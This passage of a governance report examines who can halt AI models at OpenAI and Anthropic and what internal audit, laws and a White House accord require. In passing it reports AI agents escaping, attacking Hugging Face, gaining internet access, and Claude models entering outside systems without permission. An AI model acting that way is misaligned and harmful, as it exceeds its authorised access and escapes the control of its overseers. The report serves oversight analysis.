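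Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor who chairs the committee, sits on the foundation's board but not the company's. He can attend all meetings of the company's board and its committees, and he receives the information its directors regularly get, plus anything else they get about safety, so he knows as much as they do but not necessarily more. Paul Christiano, who joined the committee in September 2026, is also a director of the foundation and a non-voting observer on the company's board. Delaware's attorney general had given OpenAI a year to have at least two foundation directors who don't serve on the company's board, according to Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Christiano's appointment seems to have met that condition about seven weeks before the deadline.

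The other foundation directors sit on both boards, so they oversee a company they also direct. Ellen Aprill, a tax law scholar, told Stokel-Walker that with so many shared directors "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards after the restructuring, run companies that OpenAI features on its website as customers.

Kolter testified in *Musk v. Altman* that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, and that its requests for more data had delayed models at other times. He said there had been no pushback. These appear to be the only publicly known cases of directors at a frontier AI developer delaying a model for safety reasons. The dates and the committee's specific concerns are not public.

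Christiano has a strong reason to use that power again. In his statement on joining, he estimated the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control of AI at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three years, and stressed that these were subjective beliefs. He also wrote that people should judge AI developers by behavior that outsiders can verify. People can't yet judge the committee that way because OpenAI discloses so little about the committee's decisions.

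The committee's members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the foundation employed anyone to help them oversee the company. But under the memorandum, the company must provide the staff and resources the foundation reasonably needs, and if the two disagree about what is reasonable, the foundation's board decides.

An internal audit team could do much of this work, but OpenAI would have to decide which committee the team reports to. The memorandum requires the company to have an Audit & Risk Committee of independent directors, but Kolter's committee, which can halt a release, belongs to the foundation. Kolter may attend the audit committee's meetings, so he could hear about a skipped test that way. But the auditor would do better to report safety findings to both committees and to meet Kolter's committee without executives present.

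### Anthropic: a trust, seven founders and the staff

Anthropic, also a public benefit corporation, went public on 19 November 2026. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust elects and removes four of the seven directors. The lawyers who designed the trust describe it in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) as a group of experts who would gradually gain the power to elect most of the board.

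The trust has five seats, one of which was vacant when Anthropic filed its prospectus in October. The chair is Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The other trustees are Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and choose their own successors.

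The founders control most other shareholder decisions. According to Anthropic's prospectus, a company owned by the seven founders holds a single share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the remaining three directors. A majority of the founders decides how to vote the share, so Dario Amodei, the chief executive, needs the support of at least three of the other six. If the founders can't agree, the share's votes are split in the same proportions as the public shareholders' votes. The share disappears once the number of founders in the company that holds it has stayed below three for 90 days.

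The trust's four seats would give it a majority, but one was vacant in late October, so its directors held three of the six filled seats. If those three had voted to dismiss Amodei and the other three had voted against, he would have stayed. Before the listing, Anthropic's certificate of incorporation also let the chief executive break ties, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post on the forum LessWrong (loops, 2026). Under that rule, Amodei could have won a tied vote even with all three of the trust's directors against him. The rule may have changed with the listing.

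The trust also can't always fill its fourth, "designated" seat by itself. 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), citing TechCrunch, reports that the board's nominating committee can reject the trust's choice for that seat, or its removal of that director without cause, and let employees decide by vote. The committee includes Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario Amodei's sister, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters story. If the trust's other three directors disagree with the three whom the founders elect, the designated director, whom the staff may have chosen, has the deciding vote. At OpenAI in 2023, most of the staff sided with the chief executive.

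The power of Anthropic's trust has no expiry date, but the original design let large enough majorities of shareholders change the trust without the trustees' consent. In October 2026, loops found no provision in the certificate for overriding the trust, but the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published, may contain one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees to overrule the trust if they act together. If he is right, the trustees can restrain a chief executive who has lost the support of the founders or the employees, but perhaps not one who still has both.

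*Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a Wall Street Journal article published in German four days before the IPO filing, reported that Anthropic's trust could block important company decisions under undisclosed terms. The prospectus describes narrower powers. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the trustees have no authority over day-to-day management or strategy. They can give advice and replace directors, but they don't approve models.

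It is less clear whether the board approves them. Kevin Frazier, who directs a program on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit rule in the prospectus that leaves such decisions to the board. Anthropic's board does have a safety and risk committee. Its members in October were Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft and General Motors. The trust had chosen both, so they don't owe their seats to the founders' votes. But neither is an AI researcher, and they need someone other than management to tell them whether a test was any good.

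### Who ordered the halts of 2026?

OpenAI and Anthropic stopped or delayed work on several models in 2026. Executives explained some of these decisions in public, but it is not publicly known whether directors voted on any of them.

In the weeks before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, employees decided not to stop testing. On 27 June, staff linked suspicious activity to an evaluation but advised that stopping the evaluation "was not required". After an outage in early July, OpenAI resumed testing the models' hacking abilities on 7 July, four days before the attack. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the Safety and Security Committee about the earlier escapes. OpenAI later said the committee would oversee the investigation.

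On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it was slowing training while it developed new safeguards. Its unreleased Astra model might have reached the "critical" level of hacking ability, the highest in the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI restarted its largest training run ten days later. Outsiders could not tell whether the committee had ordered the pause. Not For Private Gain attributes it to the company and asks OpenAI to disclose when the committee has used its powers.

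OpenAI's second pause, from 20 September to 1 October, covered training and evaluation of its most capable models. A research model had gained limited access to the internet, as OpenAI explained that November in *Managing frontier AI risk*. Again, it is unclear whether the directors made the decision or only heard about it.

OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to the Reuters story *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Jain works for management, which suggests that executives made the decision, though the committee could have asked for it. Kolter testified months earlier, so this was not one of the two delays he described.

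In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. This appears to have been an executive's decision, and it is not publicly known whether the board approved it. The delay went further than some outsiders expected. A month earlier, Mowshowitz had concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would not slow down unless the rest of the industry did.

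These halts are evidence that executives will sometimes accept a delay, but only weak evidence that directors could impose one on a chief executive who wants to release a model. Executives who order a pause can also end it when they like, perhaps because a competitor has just released something better.

Directors could reserve the decision to resume after a halt. They can't order every stop themselves, since they are part-time and an escaping agent may do damage within minutes. OpenAI says it can now stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order, so the staff on duty need authority to give that order. Restarting is rarely as urgent. Before the board agreed, internal auditors could check whether the promised safeguards were in place and whether anyone had tested them.

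### Do these structures protect the mission or the founders?

Directors normally answer to shareholders, who may replace a board that gives up profits for safety. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* argues that becoming a public benefit corporation doesn't solve this problem, because the law then allows directors to consider the public's interests but doesn't make them accountable to the public. The trust is meant to provide that accountability through trustees who can replace directors and don't gain financially from a model's release.

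The founders' votes further protect the board from investors. If Anthropic's board delayed a model and the company lost $5 billion in sales, public shareholders could sell their shares but could not elect a more aggressive board. Neither could Amazon and Google, which own shares without ordinary voting rights. Once the founders' special share is gone, the board will split into three groups with staggered three-year terms, which would slow a hostile takeover.

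Investors don't seem to do badly under such arrangements. According to Ritter's figures, since 1980 tech companies with more than one class of shares have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years on the market, while those with a single class have trailed by 2.4 points. But share prices don't measure safety, and the difference may arise because better companies are able to insist on founder control.

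The same votes would also protect the founders if they were the problem. Anthropic's founders helped choose the first trustees, and Frazier calls relying on five people "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". Daniela Amodei chairs the board that oversees her brother. She can serve on the nominating committee only because the trust's control of the board exempts Anthropic from a Nasdaq rule. Mowshowitz considers the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body, and none of its four members in October was mainly known for work on AI safety.

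The founders also still have a lot of money at stake. Each owns about 240 million shares, worth roughly $21 billion at the $1.5 trillion valuation that Reuters expected before the listing. They have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, which would leave each with about $4 billion.

Whether protection from shareholders helps the mission depends on who is left to hold the executives to account. At Meta and SpaceX, the person who controls the vote also runs the company, so his control protects the mission only if he wants it to. OpenAI's structure is formally stronger because Altman has no votes to replace the foundation's directors, but nearly all of them share responsibility for the company's commercial success. Anthropic's trust is a check on the executives as long as it keeps its seats filled and the staff don't side with the founders against it. The public cannot yet verify much of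 this for OpenAI or Anthropic, because Anthropic has not published the trust agreement and OpenAI has not published the contract behind its committee's approval right.

### When the chief executive controls the votes

Internal audit loses much of its protection if the chief executive controls the shareholder votes. Even if only the board may dismiss the chief audit executive, he can replace the directors and have the new ones dismiss her. She and the directors know this, so she may soften a finding about him even if he doesn't pressure her, and they may avoid asking her for more.

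A head of internal audit can still be useful to a chief executive who can overrule the board. Zuckerberg and Musk can't personally check whether their researchers ran every safety test, and their managers have reasons to send them good news. Suppose auditors find 42 serious problems, and 30 are staff mistakes that the chief executive didn't know about and would want to fix. The other 12 result from his own choices, such as a launch date that leaves no time for testing. Even if he refuses to change those choices, the audit would still lead to 30 fixes. But the other 12 problems may include the most dangerous ones, since only he can decide to accept the largest risks.

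An audit report can also give directors a legal reason to press the chief executive for answers and record them. Their oversight duty applies even if one person elected them all, so they can't safely ignore an auditor's written evidence of lawbreaking.

The best time to limit a chief executive who can replace the board is before he wants something specific. In January, he may agree that the release system should block any model that hasn't finished testing, because no launch depends on it yet. If he wants an exception in June, he has to ask engineers to switch off a control that he approved, and the auditors can report the request to the board. The directors can then object or resign in public, but they can't stop the release if he is willing to replace them.

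## What do laws, stock exchange rules and pledges require of boards?

A chief executive who controls the votes can weaken internal audit unless someone outside the company insists on it. As of December 2026, no American law or stock exchange rule requires an AI company to have internal auditors who report to the board on the safety of its models. A European Union code of practice and an accord that six companies signed with President Donald Trump come closer to requiring this, but both are voluntary.

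| Rule or pledge | Must there be internal audit? | Must it report to the board? | Does the rule cover AI safety? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York Stock Exchange | Yes | Yes, to the audit committee | Only if the company chooses to include it |
| Nasdaq | No | Not applicable | No |
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act | No | Not applicable | No, only financial reporting |
| EU code of practice | Yes, or an equivalent, unless the company justifies another arrangement | Yes, or to another independent body | Yes |
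| California's SB 53 | No | Not applicable, but directors must see some staff complaints | Yes |
| New York's RAISE Act | No | Not applicable | Yes |
| Illinois's SB 315 | No, but an outside audit every year from 2028 | Not applicable | Yes |
| White House accord | An internal team, which may or may not be internal audit | Yes, to a board committee | Yes |

### Stock exchange rules

The plainest requirement comes from the New York Stock Exchange, which obliges nearly every American company it lists to have an internal audit function. The function must give management and the audit committee ongoing assessments of the company's risk management and internal controls. A company can hire an outside firm for this, but not the firm that audits its accounts. A newly public company has a year to comply. The audit committee must oversee the function's performance and meet the internal auditors separately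 from time to time.

This rule doesn't limit internal audit to finance, so auditors could examine whether a model's safety tests work. But the exchange lets the company choose what to audit, so a developer whose auditors looked only at invoices and travel expenses would probably comply. Unlike the profession's standards, the rule also doesn't reserve decisions to hire or dismiss the chief audit executive for the board.

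Nasdaq has no equivalent rule. It proposed one in 2013 but withdrew it a few months later, after receiving critical letters, and does not appear to have tried again. It does require an audit committee of at least three independent directors.

This difference matters because major AI companies, including Alphabet, Meta and Nvidia, are listed on Nasdaq. Anthropic is listed there too, according to Revell (2026), in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*, and Scripps News' *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026) calls its public stock offering the biggest ever. OpenAI has no listed shares. In September 2026 Sam Altman said it would delay going public until it could "make confident safety decisions", as Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. If OpenAI eventually chose the New York Stock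 Exchange over Nasdaq, it would have to have internal audit within a year of listing.

Many Nasdaq companies have internal auditors anyway. One reason is a federal law that doesn't mention them in its main requirements.

### The Sarbanes-Oxley Act

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002, the month WorldCom filed for bankruptcy. The Act applies to companies with publicly traded shares and is meant to make their accounts trustworthy in three ways.

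US exchanges may not list a company unless every member of its audit committee is independent, which rules out anyone who takes consulting fees from the company. The committee hires, pays and oversees the external auditor, so the finance chief can't fire an auditor who asks difficult questions. It can hire its own lawyers at the company's expense. It must also have a way to receive complaints about accounting, including anonymous ones from employees. These rules also apply to companies with a controlling shareholder, so Meta needs an independent audit committee even though Mark Zuckerberg can replace its members.

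The Sarbanes-Oxley Act makes the chief executive and the finance chief personally answerable by requiring them to sign a certificate with each quarterly and annual report. They confirm, among other things, that they have told the external auditor and the audit committee about serious weaknesses in the financial controls and about any fraud by managers, however small. An executive who knowingly certifies a false report can go to prison for up to 10 years, or up to 20 if the false certification was willful.

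Management must assess every year whether the controls over financial reporting work, and at larger companies the external auditor must give a separate opinion. A big company may have hundreds of these controls to test before the external auditor arrives, and companies often give part of that work to internal audit. This requirement has probably done more to spread internal audit than any exchange rule, but it also keeps internal auditors busy with finance.

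If an AI company signs a $200 million contract, its controls over financial reporting have to make sure that the contract exists and that the accountants record the revenue in the right year. If the company skips a test for biological weapons, none of those controls has failed. The executives can truthfully certify the accounts, and the external auditor can approve them. The skipped test would matter only indirectly, for example if it led to lawsuits large enough to affect the accounts, or if the company had told investors that it ran every test.

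The Act is still a useful model. A version for AI safety would let independent directors choose the outside evaluator and require the chief executive to certify that the company had run its tests and told the board about every known weakness. The Act's certification of accounts would be hard to copy. A court can usually tell whether such a certificate was false because accounts have to follow detailed standards, but a certificate that a model is "safe" would be little more than an opinion. Executives could be held to a narrower certificate, such as one stating that staff finished every required test before release.

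### The EU's code of practice

The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. In August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers can choose to sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, as a way to show that they comply. The code's Safety and Security chapter covers only the most capable models, which could cause harm on a very large scale. The Act calls this systemic risk.

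Commitment 8 of that chapter deals with who is responsible for this risk inside the company. It separates four jobs:

- **Oversight** belongs to a committee of the board, such as a risk or audit committee, or to another independent body.
- **Ownership** belongs to the executives whose work creates the risk, such as the head of research.
- **Support and monitoring** belong to an executive who does not run research or product development, such as a chief risk officer.
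- **Assurance** belongs to someone such as a chief audit executive, with the support of an internal audit function or an equivalent, and of outsiders where appropriate.

This applies the Three Lines Model, with a board above it, to AI safety. The assurance has to reach the board or another independent body, so the code meets all three conditions in the table. The code also commits companies to give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. Auditors need computing power because they have to run a model to repeat a test.

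The code still gives companies discretion. A signatory that follows this arrangement can presume that it has met the commitment, but it can also choose a different one and argue that it works equally well. "Equivalent" could mean a strong team with another name or a weak substitute. Commitment 8 also doesn't specify who may dismiss the head of the audit team. Signatories must explain how they have divided responsibility when they submit their safety framework to the EU's AI Office, so at least one regulator can ask about it.

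OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the AI Act, which requires it to assess and reduce systemic risks but does not mention internal audit. Meta could therefore satisfy the Act with a thorough risk team that reports only to management.

### California, New York and Illinois

American states have concentrated on what developers tell the public and the authorities. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies its main duties to developers that build very large models and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework that explains, among other things, which governance practices make sure that staff follow it. Those practices do not have to include internal audit, so a company could write that its compliance team checks the work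 and reports to the chief executive.

The law does give employees one way to get their concerns to the board. Large developers must give employees who work on serious safety risks an anonymous way to report a major danger or a breach of the law. The company must update the employee every month on its investigation. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except anyone the employee has accused of wrongdoing.

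If the two OpenAI employees who emailed executives about poor monitoring had used such a channel instead, and their warning had been serious enough to qualify, the directors should have seen it within about three months. That might still have been too late to prevent the attack on Hugging Face. The directors would also have received management's response with the warning, and SB 53 doesn't give them anyone independent to check whether the employees or management were right. Internal auditors could do that, so the law is more useful at a company that has them.

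New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires large developers to publish safety frameworks. It gives them 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with California's usual 15 days. Like SB 53, it does not require internal audit, but the short deadline gives boards a practical reason to want it. OpenAI needed about a week after the July attack to work out what had happened. An auditor could check in advance whether a company's staff would recognise an incident quickly enough to meet the deadline.

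In both states, the maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, which is 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company above the revenue threshold. The fines alone therefore give a board little reason to do more than the minimum.

Illinois has gone further with SB 315, signed in July 2026. It is the first state law to require independent outside audits of large frontier developers, which must take place every year from 2028. California's legislature passed a similar requirement in 2024 as part of SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

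A yearly outside audit can't replace internal audit, but it may persuade boards to set up their own audit team. Executives who expect an outside audit will want to find problems before it begins, much as public companies had their own staff test financial controls after 2002. However, internal auditors may spend all their time preparing for the outside audit and examine only what it will cover.

### The White House accord

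Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the accord on 29 September 2026. The leaders were Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that AI companies use. Microsoft, whose safety framework scored highest for internal audit in SaferAI's comparison, did not sign.

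The accord followed several incidents in which AI models had got into outside systems. Anthropic alone had reported four cases of its Claude models accessing other organisations' systems without permission, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's official name for AI.) The companies promised four layers of controls and audits, which Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) sets out in full:

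1. Internal controls monitor what models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and should keep models from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team makes sure that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
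4. An independent committee of the board oversees all of this. It receives reports from the people who run the controls, from the internal auditors and from the external ones, and makes sure that problems get fixed.

The fourth layer is the most useful for directors. They are to hear from three groups, one from outside the company, instead of relying on the chief executive's summary. If the staff who run a filter call it reliable but the outside evaluator gets past it in an afternoon, the committee should receive both reports.

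The companies set no dates in September. On 3 December they met the government's AI task force, chaired by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, and agreed on five, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

| What each company has committed to | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up the internal team | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
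| Publish a plan, with dates, for its technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum standards for the controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to convene the independent board committee for a compliance review | 31 January 2027 |

The last promise, to hold the committee meeting, is weaker than the others because the White House's wording is that each company "will aim to" hold it, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The News International's *Trump administration's latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026) describes the meeting as an obligation.

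Companies have to hire an auditor a month before they need any standards for the auditor to apply. The auditor may be tempted to help write those standards, and would then be judging its own work. The standards and the committee meeting also share a deadline, so in January the directors may have little to review beyond whether the team exists and the auditor has a contract. Stan notes that auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, so a company could hire one on 31 December and wait until 2028 for the first finding.

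### Is the internal team really internal audit?

It could be. The accord's second layer, to "empower an internal team" that checks whether controls are "operating as intended" (Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes the text), is close to a description of the third line. The fourth layer even refers to internal auditors and has them report to directors. But a reporting line is only part of what makes auditors independent:

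| Feature | Internal audit under the profession's standards | Internal team under the accord |
|---|---|---|
| Main task | Checks controls, risk management and governance | Checks controls |
| Reports to directors | Yes | Yes |
| Independent of management | Yes | Not specified |
| Who can dismiss its head | Only the board | Not specified |
| Who approves its budget | The board | Not specified |
| Access to evidence | Unrestricted | Not specified |
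| Role in fixing problems | Checks that managers have fixed them | "Ensures" that someone fixes them, which could include doing it |

Unless a company specifies otherwise, the head of the team is an ordinary employee whom executives can dismiss. The News International calls the planned teams independent, but the White House's statement promises only "an internal team". The accord uses "independent" only for the external auditor and the board committee.

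Two companies could check their controls in very different ways and both tell the White House on 31 January that they had kept the promise. At the first, eight people check the controls under the head of safety, who answers to the chief technology officer. The officer's staff edit the team's quarterly report before it goes to the directors. This is a second-line team whose reports reach the board, not internal audit. The second company does have internal audit, because the board committee appoints a chief audit executive, approves her budget and meets her alone.

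The December statement made the team's job less clear. In September, the team was to check whether the controls work. In December, the plan was for the companies to form a team and hire an auditor "to monitor model safety", as quoted in The Jerusalem Post. Monitoring a model is itself a control, and staff who watch for escaping agents can't also judge independently how well they watch. A company that takes the December wording literally will still need somebody to check the team.

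There are similar doubts about the board committee that is supposed to review whether the accord is kept. Anthropic already has a safety and risk committee that could do this. OpenAI has to decide whether its foundation's Safety and Security Committee counts or whether the company's own Audit & Risk Committee should do the work. SpaceX, which owns xAI, will have to set up an AI safety committee or give the work to its audit committee. At both Meta and SpaceX, the executive who signed the accord can replace the directors who are supposed to review whether he has kept it.

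A board could remove most of the uncertainty about the team in one meeting by adopting an audit charter and giving itself sole power to appoint and dismiss the team's head. The accord's four layers allow this but don't require it.

### Objections to the accord

The accord creates no new regulatory requirements and, as The News International points out, sets no clear consequences for a company that breaks it. Trump called it "morally binding". A company that missed the December deadline and admitted doing so would probably not have broken any law.

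The accord has some legal force, mostly against companies that falsely claim to have met it and very little against those that do the work badly. American consumer protection law forbids deceptive claims, and investors can sue a listed company that misleads them, so a false announcement that an independent auditor had approved a model's safeguards could be expensive. The accord may also affect the directors' oversight duty, because a committee that receives written warnings will find it hard to argue later that it knew nothing.

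Other critics worry more about the auditors. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) argues that the accord leaves open who is qualified to assess an AI company, what independence requires and how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. She gives the example of an assessment firm that agrees to a narrow scope, runs its tests and issues a favorable report. There is reason to doubt the firm's objectivity if it also helped design the controls, and customers may mistake its limited finding for approval of the whole system if the largest risks were outside its scope.

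Desai wants minimum qualifications for assessors, published methods, disclosure of business relationships and independent reviews of the assessors' work. She also points out that the job needs two kinds of expertise. People who test models know how a model might be attacked, and professional auditors know how to examine governance and evidence, but having one kind of expertise doesn't automatically mean having the other.

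An auditor makes a related case in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), adding that a credible market would protect careful auditors from rivals who undercut them. Undercutting is a real problem under the accord. If one firm charges $2 million for a four-month review and another charges $200,000 for two weeks of interviews, both reviews would count, and an executive in a hurry will prefer the second.

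Both critics sell audits. Desai discloses in her article that she runs Schellman, a firm that provides the accredited AI assurance she is writing about. Requiring accreditation would bring such firms customers and keep out cheaper competitors, and perhaps also small research groups that test models well but have never sought a certificate. This is a reason to look closely at the remedies the critics propose, but anyone can confirm the gap they describe by reading the third layer.

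Before 2002, American accounting firms largely regulated themselves and could sell profitable consulting to the companies they audited. One of them, Arthur Andersen, approved WorldCom's false accounts. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act then banned external auditors from doing several other jobs for the same client, including its internal audit. The Act also created a board to register and inspect accounting firms, but no such body exists for AI auditors.

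Disclosure doesn't remove the basic conflict of interest, which is that the developer chooses and pays its own assessor. Boards don't have to wait for a law here either. If the committee in the fourth layer hired the external auditor and decided what the auditor would examine, as audit committees do with accountants, executives would have much less influence over the result.

### The case for self-regulation

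The accord's defenders see its lightness as an advantage. Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing", and his adviser David Sacks said that they were "accepting responsibility" for safety, according to Basu. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, offers a more qualified defence. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) calls the framework in many ways a positive step towards a standard for self-regulation, but says that it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

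Speed is the best argument on this side. If the companies meet their deadlines, all six will have an internal team, an external auditor and written standards about four months after signing. Illinois passed its law two months before the accord, but the audits it requires don't begin until 2028. The companies have also agreed to meet regularly and update their standards as models improve, which legislators would find difficult to do with a law. Nobody yet knows which tests and controls work best, so a law that set the details now might well get them wrong.

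But the companies writing these standards are competing with each other, and each has a reason to keep them easy to meet. A voluntary accord also works worst for the companies that care least about safety, since they can sign it, hire the cheapest auditor and carry on as before. It makes sense to leave the technical details to the industry for now, but not the rules on auditors' independence. Other industries worked out long ago who should be able to dismiss an auditor, and the answer doesn't change with each new AI model.

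The signers don't treat the accord as final. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", and according to the text, it may "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Laws that copied the accord's wording would have the same gaps. Legislators could close the largest one by adding one sentence that lets only the board committee appoint or dismiss the head of the internal team.
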